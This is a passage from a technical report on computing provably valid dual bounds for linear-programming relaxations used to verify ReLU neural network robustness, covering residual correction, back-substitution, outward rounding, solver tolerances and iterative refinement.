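To write the bound out, give each neuron's affine equation a multiplier ν. An undecided neuron has two more multipliers, τ for a ≥ z and η for the upper line a ≤ s(z − l), both at least 0. (In the report's usual convention, the upper line's multiplier is −η, because that row has only an upper limit.) Let g be the total weight that the next layer's equations place on a, which is the matching entry of W_{k+1}ᵀν_{k+1}. In the last hidden layer, g is the entry of w. An undecided neuron then has two residuals:

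ρ = ν − τ + sη for z, and σ = τ − η − g for a.

For an active neuron, z and a are the same variable, so there is one residual, ν − g. For an inactive neuron, a is zero and the residual of z is ν. The safe dual bound is

w₀ + Σᵢ min(gᵢpᵢ, gᵢqᵢ) + Σ (νd + slη) − Σ (correction),

where the first sum runs over the inputs, with limits pᵢ and qᵢ, and the other two run over the neurons. The term slη appears only for undecided neurons. The corrections are as follows.

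| Neuron | Correction |
|---|---|
| Active | the larger of (ν − g)l and (ν − g)u |
| Inactive | the larger of νl and νu |
| Undecided | the larger of ρl and ρu, plus u · max(σ, 0) |

A negative σ does not loosen the bound and usually reflects no error, since −σ is then the multiplier of the constraint a ≥ 0. A positive σ must come from the solver's inaccuracy.

The matrix–vector product in the residual becomes a backward pass through the network, which multiplies each layer's multipliers by the transposed weights. Convolutional layers are affine too, so they need no special treatment.

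### An example with one neuron

As a small example, suppose a neuron has a single input x between −1 and 2, with z = x and a = ReLU(z), and the objective is to minimize z − a. The objective equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its minimum is −1.

Here l = −1, u = 2 and s = 2/3, so the upper line is a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1). With a multiplier of 1, this constraint gives z − a ≥ z/3 − 2/3, which is at least −1. The LP minimum is therefore also −1.

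Suppose the solver returns a multiplier of 0.9999 for the upper line and a reduced cost of 0.3333 on z. (The reduced cost is the multiplier of a variable's own limits.) The solver's bound is then

0.9999 × (−2/3) + 0.3333 × (−1) = −0.6666 − 0.3333 = −0.9999.

This is false, because the objective equals −1 at x = −1.

Since x and z are equal, one variable can stand for both. Its residual is 0.6666 − 1 = −0.3334, and the residual of a is −0.9999 + 1 = 0.0001. Residual correction pairs the first with the lower limit of z, which is −1, and the second with the upper limit of a, which is 2. The safe dual bound is

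−0.6666 − 0.3334 − 0.0002 = −1.0002.

The bound is valid, with a bound loss of 0.0002. All of the loss comes from the residual of a.

### Proving the neuron bounds

The neuron bounds l and u are part of the variable box, so the program has to prove them too. If the objective in the example is −a, the minimum is −2. But if the program wrongly records u as 1.99, its LP excludes the input x = 2, and the "safe" bound can be as high as −1.99.

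For the first hidden layer, z is an affine function of the input box, so directed rounding gives proven bounds. Later layers are harder to bound. The simplest method carries intervals forward through the network, but it ignores how the neurons of a layer depend on one another. When Wong and Kolter tried it on a small random network with four hidden layers, it gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47 for an output that actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85.

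A tighter method treats each neuron as the network's output and solves two LPs over the earlier layers, one to minimise z and one to maximise it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this for every neuron in their test networks. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. Each LP needs its own safe dual bound. To get an upper limit on z, the program computes a safe lower bound on −z and reverses its sign.

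The program has to prove the limits layer by layer, because the triangles in each layer depend on limits from earlier layers. Rounding a limit outwards is safe, since a wider interval gives a larger triangle that contains the original one.

In branch-and-bound, limits proved for the whole input box remain valid in every subproblem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found it too slow to recompute all the limits at every step, so *Beta-CROWN* reuses the limits from the first computation and updates only those of the neurons it branches on.

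### Rounding the relaxation outwards

The LP's own coefficients can also be wrong. In the example, the slope s = 2/3 has no exact floating-point form. If a four-digit machine stores 0.6666, the upper line reaches only 0.6666 × 3 = 1.9998 at z = 2, where the ReLU's value is 2. The LP then excludes a point the network can reach. Minimizing −a over this LP gives −1.9998, but the network reaches −2.

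The remedy is to choose a line that provably lies on or above the ReLU. Because the ReLU is convex, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval. A line ŝz + t is valid if

ŝl + t ≥ 0 and ŝu + t ≥ u.

The program can therefore store any slope ŝ close to u/(u − l) and set t to the larger of −ŝl and u − ŝu, rounded up. For ŝ = 0.6666 this gives t = 0.6668, and for ŝ = 0.6667 it gives t = 0.6667. The two lower inequalities need no adjustment because their coefficients, 0 and 1, can be stored exactly.

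Wong and Kolter write the upper line without a division, as

(u − l)a − uz ≤ −ul.

In this form, u is exact, and the program only has to round u − l down and −ul up. Since a cannot be negative, both changes weaken the inequality. A third option is to keep s as a narrow interval and evaluate the safe bound with it, as Jansson's theorem allows for uncertain data.

The limits of the input box, x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε, must also be rounded outwards. The weights are already floating-point numbers, so they enter the LP exactly, but w is the difference between two rows of weights and may not be exactly representable in floating point. The program can avoid that subtraction by keeping both scores as variables, with objective coefficients of 1 and −1.

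### Recomputing the multipliers layer by layer

Residual correction accepts the solver's multipliers and pays for their errors. In a layered network, a program can instead discard most of them and calculate replacements that satisfy the dual equations. This calculation is called back-substitution:

1. Start with the coefficient g that the margin gives to each a in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each term ga by a lower bound that depends on z:
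   - For an active neuron, use gz.
   - For an inactive neuron, use 0.
   - For an undecided neuron with g ≥ 0, use gαz, where α is any number between 0 and 1.
   - For an undecided neuron with g < 0, use gs(z − l).
3. Replace each z by its affine function of the previous layer, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. Then set each input to whichever of its limits gives the smaller value.

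Each replacement can only lower the expression, so the final number is a lower bound on the margin. The third replacement is valid because αz is never greater than max(z, 0) when α is between 0 and 1.

Wong and Kolter obtained this procedure from the dual of the verification LP. The coefficient of z after step 2 is the multiplier ν. When g is negative, the upper line has multiplier η = −g. When g is positive, the constraint a ≥ z has multiplier αg and a ≥ 0 has multiplier (1 − α)g. These choices satisfy every dual equation, so only the lower slopes α remain free, one for each undecided neuron.

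Salman and colleagues showed that several separately developed verification methods do the same calculation with different slopes. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines a certificate as a dual feasible point of the relaxed LP and notes that bound propagation can be read as producing such a point layer by layer.

To use back-substitution as a repair, the program needs only the slopes from the LP solver. Wang and colleagues give the conversion

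α = τ/(τ + μ),

where μ is the solver's multiplier for a ≥ 0. If both are zero, any slope will do. A solver error can push the ratio slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the program moves it back to the nearer end. It then recomputes everything else.

In the one-neuron example, the coefficient of a is −1, so the upper line gets a multiplier of exactly 1 in place of the solver's 0.9999. On a four-digit machine with ŝ = t = 0.6667, the result is

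z − a ≥ 0.3333z − 0.6667 ≥ −1.0000.

In general, the bound is −1 up to rounding.

A difference of 0.0002 can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the next table, the objective includes an added constant, so the margin is z − a plus that constant.

| Constant | True minimum margin | Solver's bound | Residual correction | Back-substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99995 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 | −0.00025 | −0.00005 |
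| 1.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In the first row, the solver's bound certifies a network that can give the wrong answer, and both repairs prevent this. In the second row, the network is robust, but only back-substitution yields a valid proof.

### The rounding errors that remain

Back-substitution uses floating-point arithmetic too, so its dual equations hold only up to rounding. A program can make the bound rigorous in two ways.

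A verifier can do the entire calculation in interval arithmetic. Each coefficient then has a proven range, but the ranges widen from layer to layer as they are multiplied by the weights.

Alternatively, the program can run back-substitution in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and use the results as new multipliers for residual correction. It computes each residual directly from the stored multipliers, so an error in one layer adds to that layer's correction without passing through all the others. The residuals are about 10⁻¹⁶ times the number of terms times their size, far below a solver's tolerance.

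Many neurons need no correction. If g is positive, the program can set τ to the stored value of ν, which makes the residual of z exactly zero. The residual of a is then ν − g, or about −(1 − α)g. Unless α is extremely close to 1 or g is extremely small, this residual is negative and needs no correction.

The last step depends on the shape of the input region. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the smallest value of gᵀx is gᵀx₀ − ε Σ|gᵢ|. For a Euclidean ball with the same centre and radius ε, the length of g replaces the sum, and the program must round this length up.

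### Why the best slopes reach the LP minimum

Back-substitution gives a valid bound for any slopes, but the tightness of the bound depends on the slopes. For the same neuron, with x between −1 and 2, the objective a − z/2 equals |z|/2, so its minimum is 0. Step 2 replaces a with αz, which leaves (α − 1/2)z.

| Slope α | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.4999 | −0.0002 |
| 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | −1/6 |
| 1 | −1/2 |

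The best slope, 1/2, gives the LP minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron bounds, the largest bound over all slopes always equals the LP minimum.

The proof starts from an optimal solution of the dual LP, whose value equals the LP minimum. In that solution, the multipliers of each undecided neuron satisfy τ + μ − η = g. Suppose only one side of the triangle is in use. If g is negative, then τ = μ = 0 and η = −g. If g is positive, then η = 0 and τ + μ = g, and α determines how g is split between τ and μ. So the slopes are enough to reconstruct the whole optimal solution.

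Back-substitution cannot repair an error in the slope. In the second row of the table, an error of 0.0001 in the slope lowers the bound by 0.0002, even though the dual equations hold exactly. An error of Δ in one slope can lower the bound by about gΔ times the larger of −l and u. But the program can improve the slopes without the LP solver. Wang and colleagues adjust them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in whichever direction raises the bound. The program can stop at any time because every intermediate bound is valid.

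Wong and Kolter avoid the search by always setting α = s. Salman and colleagues compared this choice with exact LPs, which they also used to compute the neuron bounds. One of their handwritten-digit networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained in the ordinary way. When each pixel could change by up to 0.02, the fixed slopes left 35.11% of the test images without a proof of robustness, compared with 26.41% for the exact LPs. A MIP solver with a one-hour limit reduced this to 13.48%. On this network, poor slopes and the triangle relaxation itself probably leave far more images without a proof than rounding does.

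### When the neuron bounds are unusually tight

The argument about slopes relied on the assumption that, for each neuron, only the upper line or only the lower lines have positive multipliers. Wong and Kolter justify this by observing that the upper line and a lower line can both hold with equality only at the ends of the interval, where z = l or z = u. But the LP's optimal solution can lie at one of these ends, and both sides may then have positive multipliers. Together, these constraints enforce z ≥ l or z ≤ u.

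This makes no difference if the relaxation of the earlier layers already implies those limits, as it does when the program computed them by back-substitution or from the LP. It can matter when the limits come from a stronger method. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a later neuron receive

z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x.

This is always 0, and a MIP solver could prove it, but the triangles allow z to be as large as 1/2. If the objective is −z, back-substitution gives a lower bound of at most −1/2, while an LP that includes z ≤ 0 has a minimum of 0.

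The program can recover the difference by giving z ≤ 0 its own multiplier during back-substitution. With a multiplier of 1, the objective becomes −z + z = 0, which is the LP minimum. Wang and colleagues used MIP solvers to tighten the neuron bounds of some small networks, so this case arises in practice. Residual correction needs no change because it already uses the tightest available limits to bound each residual's effect.

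### Multipliers for branching constraints

Most complete verifiers branch on undecided neurons, creating one subproblem with z ≥ 0, where the neuron is active, and one with z ≤ 0, where it is inactive. The neuron's relaxation becomes exact in both subproblems, and each gains a constraint that the basic procedure ignores.

Wang and colleagues add this constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the subproblem with z ≥ 0, they subtract βz from the objective, which cannot raise it and changes the coefficient of z from g to g − β. In the subproblem with z ≤ 0, they add βz, which also cannot raise the objective and changes the coefficient from 0 to β. Back-substitution then continues as before.

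Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the objective is x − 2y, and the program has branched on a neuron with z = x − y. Without the constraint x − y ≥ 0, the bound is −3. With β = 1, the objective becomes

x − 2y − (x − y) = −y,

and the bound rises to −1, which is the true minimum. With β = 0.9999, it is −1.0002. As with the slopes, an inaccurate β weakens the bound without making it false.

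For fixed slopes, the bound is a concave function of these multipliers, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. If a subproblem's LP is infeasible, the dual is unbounded, so suitable multipliers can raise the bound as high as needed. The verifier can therefore discard the subproblem as soon as its safe bound is positive, without a separate Farkas vector.

### Multipliers for cuts

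Cutting planes can tighten the relaxation by linking neurons in different layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended back-substitution to handle them. A cut has the form

hᵀz + fᵀa + qᵀδ ≤ e,

where z and a now include neurons from every layer. Each δ is a variable that the MIP formulation uses to record whether a neuron is on (1) or off (0). If the cut has the multiplier β ≥ 0, the program adds β times the left-hand side minus e to the objective. So the constant changes by −βe, and βf joins the coefficients of a before step 2. The terms βh join the coefficients of z after step 2.

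The terms in δ need one more calculation. The MIP formulation limits a from above in two ways:

a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ can take any value between 0 and 1 and appears nowhere else, these two inequalities reduce to the triangle's upper line. If cuts give δ a total coefficient κ, the program has to keep both. When g is negative, it gives the second inequality a weight π and the first the remaining −g − π. The coefficient of δ becomes

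κ + (g + π)u − πl,

which is zero when π = (−gu − κ)/(u − l). The program restricts π to the range from 0 to −g. If the coefficient of δ is then still negative, δ = 1 is the worst case, and the program adds the coefficient to the bound. With no cuts, κ = 0 and π = −gs, which reproduces the upper line. Any π in the range gives a valid bound, so rounding it does no harm if the program accounts for the coefficient that remains on δ.

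With cuts, Zhang and colleagues' verifier solved all 300 problems in one benchmark in less than five seconds each on average. It left five unsolved after an hour when run without cuts.

The cuts still have to be valid. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from CPLEX, a commercial floating-point MIP solver, with branching switched off. If rounding has made a cut slightly too strong, the cut may exclude a real output of the network, and correcting the multipliers cannot reveal the error. A rigorous verifier would have to derive the cuts with directed rounding, as Eifler and Gleixner did for integer programs. The finite limits their method needs are always available here. The verifier can also remove unproven cuts afterwards by setting their multipliers to zero and repeating back-substitution, which gives a weaker bound that does not depend on them.

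### Checking the result separately

A verifier can save the multipliers so that a separate program can check them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a checker that evaluates dual bounds and Farkas vectors using exact fractions. The checker's running time is proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions, and its result does not depend on solver tolerances.

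If the verifier saves all the multipliers as ordinary floating-point numbers, the checker can compute the exact residuals with one multiplication per coefficient and then apply residual correction. For a layered network, the verifier could save only the slopes and the multipliers of any branching constraints and cuts, and the checker could reconstruct the others. But repeating back-substitution in exact fractions produces longer and longer numbers. The product of two 53-bit numbers can have 106 bits, and every further layer multiplies the result by more weights and slopes.

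## How much tightness is lost as networks grow?

Residual correction always gives a finite bound on a verification LP, but on a large network that bound can be too weak to prove anything. By the formula that Steffy and Wolter proved, the correction is at most

Σⱼ |δⱼ| Mⱼ,

where δⱼ is the error that the solver leaves in the dual equation of variable j, and Mⱼ is the largest magnitude that the variable's limits allow. The worst case therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the solver's error and the size of the neuron bounds.

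| Error in each dual equation | 1,000 neurons of magnitude 1 | 100,000 neurons of magnitude 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The table counts one error per neuron. An undecided neuron has two variables in the LP, z and a, which can double the figures.

These numbers come from the formula, not from experiments. No published study appears to have measured the bound loss on neural network verification LPs. The real loss is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that every dual equation has the largest permitted error and every error has the harmful sign.

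### Wide neuron bounds

The correction depends on the magnitude of a neuron's limits, but the bound loss depends on the distance between them. Let x\* be an optimal solution of the LP, and suppose that every constraint with a non-zero multiplier holds with equality there, at the limit its multiplier uses. Subtracting the safe dual bound from cᵀx\* leaves

Σⱼ (max(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ) − rⱼx\*ⱼ).

Each term is at most |rⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ), and it is zero if x\*ⱼ is already at the limit that the formula uses. For example, if an active neuron lies between 1,000 and 1,001 and has a residual of 10⁻⁶ caused entirely by solver error, its correction is about 10⁻³, but it adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the bound loss. The rest of the correction only cancels an error of the same size in the solver's own value. The difference between correction and loss hardly matters for an undecided neuron, because its limits lie on either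 side of zero and the distance between them is at most twice the larger magnitude.

The limits on neuron values tend to move apart with depth. Suppose the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 4, and each ReLU removes half the width of its interval. Intervals carried forward through this network double in width at every layer. After ten layers they are about 1,000 times as wide as at the start, so the last few layers account for most of the correction. Much of that width may be an artefact of the method. In Wong and Kolter's small random network, simple intervals gave a range about 630 times as wide as the true one, so a residual on that output would make its part of the correction about 630 times as large as necessary.

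### What a loss of 1.0 means for a proof

Whether a loss matters depends on the size of the margin, and margins have no natural unit. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any label. Most classifiers, however, are trained with the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. With softmax, a margin of m makes the right label eᵐ times as probable as the wrong one, which is about 2.7 times for a margin of 1 and about 150 times for a margin of 5. On that scale, a loss of 1.0 is serious and a loss of 10⁻⁶ is negligible.

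The correction makes the verifier fail only when the LP minimum is positive but no larger than the bound loss. Suppose the positive LP minima in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 5. A loss of 1.0 would prevent a fifth of the proofs, a loss of 0.01 one in 500, and a loss of 10⁻⁶ one in five million. Images that are hard to verify have smaller minima, so a larger share of their proofs would fail.

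### Why the error can exceed the solver's tolerance

A solver's tolerance does not always limit the error in the user's problem, because most LP solvers first rescale the rows and columns so that the coefficients have similar sizes. If a solver replaces xⱼ by Cⱼx′ⱼ, an error of δⱼ in the original dual equation becomes Cⱼδⱼ in the rescaled one. With Cⱼ = 0.001, an error that just meets a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the rescaled problem is 0.001 in the original.

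Scaling a variable does not by itself change the estimate if the error and the magnitude are in the same units. It divides the magnitude Mⱼ by Cⱼ and multiplies the error by Cⱼ, so their product stays the same. If a verifier scales each neuron to a magnitude of 1 and switches off the solver's own scaling, the worst correction for 100,000 neurons of magnitude 10 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

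Presolve, in which the solver simplifies the LP before solving it, can also increase the error. Suppose the solver uses the equation 0.001x − y = 0 to eliminate x. After solving the simplified LP, it must recover that equation's multiplier from the dual equation of x by dividing by 0.001. The division turns a rounding error of 10⁻⁹ into one of 10⁻⁶, which then appears in the dual equation of y.

Gleixner, Steffy and Wolter (2015), in *Iterative Refinement for Linear Programming*, ran SoPlex on 1,202 LPs with presolve, scaling and a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, then checked the results in exact rational arithmetic. Violations exceeded the tolerance on 99 LPs, usually by a small amount. But on de063155, whose coefficients range from about 10⁻⁷ to 10¹², the solution violated the dual constraints by almost 10⁸. Residual correction would still give a valid bound there, but it would be too loose to be useful.

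A solver's errors can also be smaller than its tolerance. On two large LPs that Gleixner and his co-authors examined in detail, the largest dual errors were about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. A verifier computes the residuals anyway, so it can calculate how much each neuron contributes to the correction.

### First-order solvers and GPUs

The simplex method and interior-point methods repeatedly factorise large matrices, and this work is hard to divide among the thousands of small processors on a graphics card (GPU). First-order methods avoid factorisation. At each step, they multiply the constraint matrix by a vector, adjust the solution and the multipliers slightly, and move any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit. The steps are quick and easy to run in parallel, but reaching high accuracy may take very many of them.

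These solvers have improved rapidly. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, moving to a GPU and a newer algorithm made such a solver about five times as fast on small problems and 22 times as fast on large ones. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) reports a further speedup of 7.1 to 11.5 times over an earlier GPU solver. *D-PDLP* (2026) extends the approach to several GPUs.

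The advantage is smaller when a verifier solves many similar LPs, because the simplex method can start from the solution of a related LP. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) points out that an earlier comparison ignored this.

Different solvers also measure errors differently. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, list the tolerances they used in a comparison.

| Solver | Feasibility tolerance | How the solver measures it |
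|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, simplex | 10⁻⁶ | Absolute |
| HiGHS, dual simplex | 10⁻⁷ | Absolute |
| Gurobi, interior point | 10⁻⁸ | Relative |
| GPU first-order solvers | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸ | Relative |

For the GPU solvers, the relative test on the dual equations is

‖Aᵀλ + μ − c‖₂ ≤ ε(1 + ‖c‖₂),

where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a vector and μ holds the multipliers of the variable limits. Since this limits the combined error of all the equations, the worst correction grows only with the square root of the number of variables. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ε(1 + ‖c‖₂)M√n for n variables of magnitude M. With 100,000 variables of magnitude 10 and an objective of length 1, that is about 0.6 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and about 0.00006 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

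So a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can give a better guarantee than an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on each equation. In practice, though, the simplex method often leaves errors far below its tolerance. A first-order method approaches the solution gradually and stops once it meets its tolerance, so its error is likely to be close to that tolerance.

A detail of Lu and Tang's solver is useful here. When it checks whether to stop, it tries two choices of μ. One is c − Aᵀλ, with any entry that would need a missing variable limit set to zero. A verification LP has no missing limits if the program supplies all the neuron bounds. The dual equations then hold up to rounding, and the dual value that the solver computes is Neumaier and Shcherbina's bound without the directed rounding. The solver also requires the primal value p and the dual value d to satisfy

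|p − d| ≤ ε(1 + |p| + |d|).

If the solver stops with this choice of μ, its stopping rule keeps the corrected bound close to p. When both values are near 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, they differ by at most about 0.0003. This does not strictly limit the loss in the bound, because p comes from a solution that may slightly violate the constraints. The solver may also stop with the other choice of μ, for which the gap does not include the correction. To get a tight bound, a verifier should therefore use only the first choice in the stopping test.

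Loose tolerances can also make a solver report the wrong status. Lu and Tang tested their solver without presolve on 334 LPs that were infeasible or unbounded. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it reported 41 of them as solved to optimality, compared with three at 10⁻⁸. On an infeasible subproblem, this mistake can slow a verifier down, but it cannot make the safe dual bound invalid.

### Single and double precision in the correction

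Even perfect multipliers would leave some loss, because the program has to round when it computes the residuals. Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, use a standard formula for such errors. If each operation has a relative error of at most ε, the combined relative error of n operations is at most

nε/(1 − nε), provided that nε < 1.

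When a layer has 4,096 neurons, the residual of each neuron in the previous layer is a sum of up to 4,096 products, so the next table applies the formula with n = 4,096. The last column assumes 100,000 neurons of magnitude 10, with the absolute values of the terms in each dual equation adding up to 1.

| Precision | Error of one operation | Error of the sum | Possible effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
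| Double | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Single | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 240 |
| Half | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The errors scale with the sum of the terms' absolute values, not with the residual. The residual is usually a tiny difference between much larger numbers, so the errors can be large relative to it. Directed rounding can also double the error of each operation, and the errors cannot cancel because they all go in the same direction.

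In double precision, rounding inside the correction therefore matters much less than a solver error of 10⁻⁶. In single precision, rounding can make the correction useless on a large network, even if the multipliers are excellent.

The verifier needs double precision only for the residuals and the final sum. It can find the multipliers in single precision and treat the stored values as exact. Rounding the multipliers to single precision introduces a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ in each one, which can loosen the bound by up to 0.06 under the table's assumptions. That loss may be acceptable when the margin is large, and the double-precision calculation needs only one extra pass through the network.

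### Refining the multipliers

Setting a much smaller solver tolerance does not always work. Gleixner and his co-authors avoided 10⁻¹² in their tests because too strict a tolerance can make the solver break down numerically. Their alternative is iterative refinement, which SoPlex uses to solve LPs exactly.

For an LP that minimises cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ l, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Solve the LP in floating-point arithmetic to get a solution x and multipliers λ.
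2. Compute the errors b − Ax, l − x and c − Aᵀλ in exact fractions. Stop if they are small enough.
3. Choose two scaling factors, P for the primal errors and D for the dual errors. Each is about 1 divided by the largest violation, with a cap on how fast it can grow from one round to the next.
4. Solve a new LP with the same matrix A, the objective D(c − Aᵀλ), the right-hand side P(b − Ax) and the lower limits P(l − x).
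5. Divide its solution by P and its multipliers by D, add them to x and λ, and return to step 2.

Without the scaling, all the remaining errors would be within the solver's tolerance, so it would accept zero as a solution of the new LP. Dividing the new multipliers by D also divides their error by D. If every solve is accurate to 10⁻⁶, the error is 10⁻⁶ after the first solve, 10⁻¹² after the second and 10⁻¹⁸ after the third.

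One of their examples minimises x₁ + (1 − 10⁻⁶)x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 2, with both variables at least 0. If the solver returns λ = 1, the resulting bound of 2 is false, because the point (0, 2) has the value 2 − 2 × 10⁻⁶. The reduced costs c − Aᵀλ are 0 and −10⁻⁶. Multiplying them by 10⁶ gives the new objective −x₂, whose optimal multiplier is −1. Dividing this multiplier by 10⁶ and adding the result to λ gives 1 − 10⁻⁶, which is exactly optimal.

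Multiplying the original problem by a huge factor at the start does not save a solve, because floating-point numbers have a fixed relative precision and the rounding errors grow with the data. Refinement works because it subtracts the part of the solution that the solver has already found before scaling up the rest.

The algorithm reached an accuracy of 10⁻⁵⁰ on 1,195 of the 1,202 LPs. On LPs that took at least two seconds, it increased the average time by 3% when the first solve had already found the final basis, and by 7% when it had not. On momentum3, an LP with 949,495 non-zero coefficients, the first solve took 190.4 seconds. One refinement then took 0.6 seconds and reduced the largest dual error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁷. On the LP called world, the dual error repeatedly returned to about 10⁻¹³ during the first nine rounds, which would still be accurate enough for most verification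 problems.

One refinement is usually enough for a verifier in principle. In the example with 100,000 neurons, reducing the dual error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² reduces the worst correction from 1.0 to 10⁻⁶. More rounds help little if the program computes the correction in double precision, because rounding in that computation can already loosen the bound by up to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The running times for refinement come from general LPs solved by the simplex method, however, and the matrices of neural networks are often much denser. Computing their residuals in exact fractions could take considerably longer. If only a fixed accuracy is needed, Gleixner et al. suggest extended-precision arithmetic instead.

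Refinement also helps with infeasible subproblems. From an approximate Farkas vector, their program computes a radius R and proves that every feasible solution has at least one entry of magnitude R or more. If the weighted constraints add up to dᵀx ≥ d₀ with d₀ positive, then R is d₀ divided by the sum of the |dⱼ|. For example, if d₀ = 1 and d has 100,000 entries of size 10⁻⁶, then R = 10. If all neuron bounds have magnitudes below 10, the subproblem has no solution. Otherwise, refining the vector makes d smaller and R larger until the proof succeeds.

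### When refinement stalls

*Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (2019) proves that the number of solves grows only in proportion to the number of digits required. The proof assumes that the solver always meets a fixed absolute tolerance on the rescaled LPs, which real solvers cannot guarantee.

If the solver fails on one of these LPs, the program can try different settings for presolve, scaling and tolerances. *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (2023) combines refinement with repeating the floating-point solve with more digits. Casablanca and colleagues' solver also increases the precision step by step, and it can stop once proven upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by no more than a user-set limit. A verifier can often stop sooner, because a positive lower bound proves the property and a negative upper bound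 on the LP minimum shows that better multipliers cannot prove it.

Refinement has a different weakness when the underlying solver is a first-order method. *Solution Size Growth as an Obstacle to Iterative Refinement for Linear Optimization* (Graven and Nannicini, 2026) constructs LPs in which the correction each round must find can grow exponentially. Each round magnifies the area around the current solution, but two of the variables have to jump back and forth by a fixed distance, so the magnified jump is larger every time.

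The larger numbers hardly affect the simplex method or interior-point methods, which need only a few more digits to handle them. But the running time of some first-order methods grows polynomially with the size of the solution, which can cancel the benefit of refinement. It is unclear whether the GPU solvers described above would have this problem on verification LPs, because Graven and Nannicini's examples are deliberately extreme and these solvers restart their calculations in a way that improves convergence on LPs.

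### Tighter bounds and more branching

Halving the width of every neuron's range halves the worst loss and can also tighten the triangle relaxation, so tighter neuron limits are useful even when solver errors are tiny. The amount of computation they require depends on how the verifier gets them. Back-substitution needs one backward pass for each limit, while solving two LPs per neuron means 200,000 LPs for a network with 100,000 neurons. Hoen and Gleixner use a faster method for integer programs, deriving variable limits from individual constraints in exact arithmetic before the search begins. A verifier could also save computation by tightening the ranges of only the neurons that contribute most to the correction, since the program computes each contribution separately.

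Branching is a less direct remedy. Complete verifiers already use it, as Tsao and Talbot note in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. Splitting a neuron removes its triangle relaxation and can raise the LP minimum enough that it stays positive after a small correction is subtracted. But ten splits can create 1,024 subproblems, each with its own solver errors. Suppose the network's true minimum margin is 0.5 and the correction is 1.0. At least one subproblem contains the worst input, so its LP minimum cannot exceed 0.5 however many neurons are split. The proof then succeeds only if the correction there falls below 0.5, either because the ranges shrink or because the multipliers improve.

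It therefore makes sense to repair the multipliers before branching. Refinement requires one more LP solve, and back-substitution avoids the solver's errors in the dual equations altogether. Branching is more useful when the triangle relaxation itself is too loose.

### Evidence from program analysis

Some measured comparisons of rigorous LP methods come from program analysis, though on very small problems. The field aims to prove facts about every possible run of a program, such as that an array index always stays in range. Many analysers use LPs to bound the program's variables, and a false bound can make them miss an error.

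Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Rigorous Linear Programming Practical for Program Analysis*, found that residual correction and Jansson's method could be too conservative for program analysis, especially when variables lacked finite bounds. They developed a third method based on Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which pairs every inequality that bounds a variable from above with every inequality that bounds it from below, then combines each pair so that the variable cancels. For example, adding x + y ≤ 5 and −x + 2y ≤ 1 eliminates x and gives 3y ≤ 6. Introducing a variable for the objective value and eliminating all the others leaves inequalities that bound the objective.

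To make the result rigorous, the program rounds the limits outwards and represents uncertain coefficients as intervals. Because the original variables are non-negative, it can then replace each variable's coefficient interval with the interval's lower end. Exact integer programming also uses this rounding rule.

In their introductory example, which has three variables with no upper limits, the exact minimum is about 6.0416667. Residual correction gave a lower bound of −∞, Jansson's method gave one about 8 × 10⁻⁷ too low, and elimination gave one within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the minimum. They then generated 575 random LPs with 4 to 18 variables and 6 to 25 constraints. Elimination gave the tightest bound on 548 of them, Jansson's method on 35 and residual correction on 11, with ties counted for every method involved.

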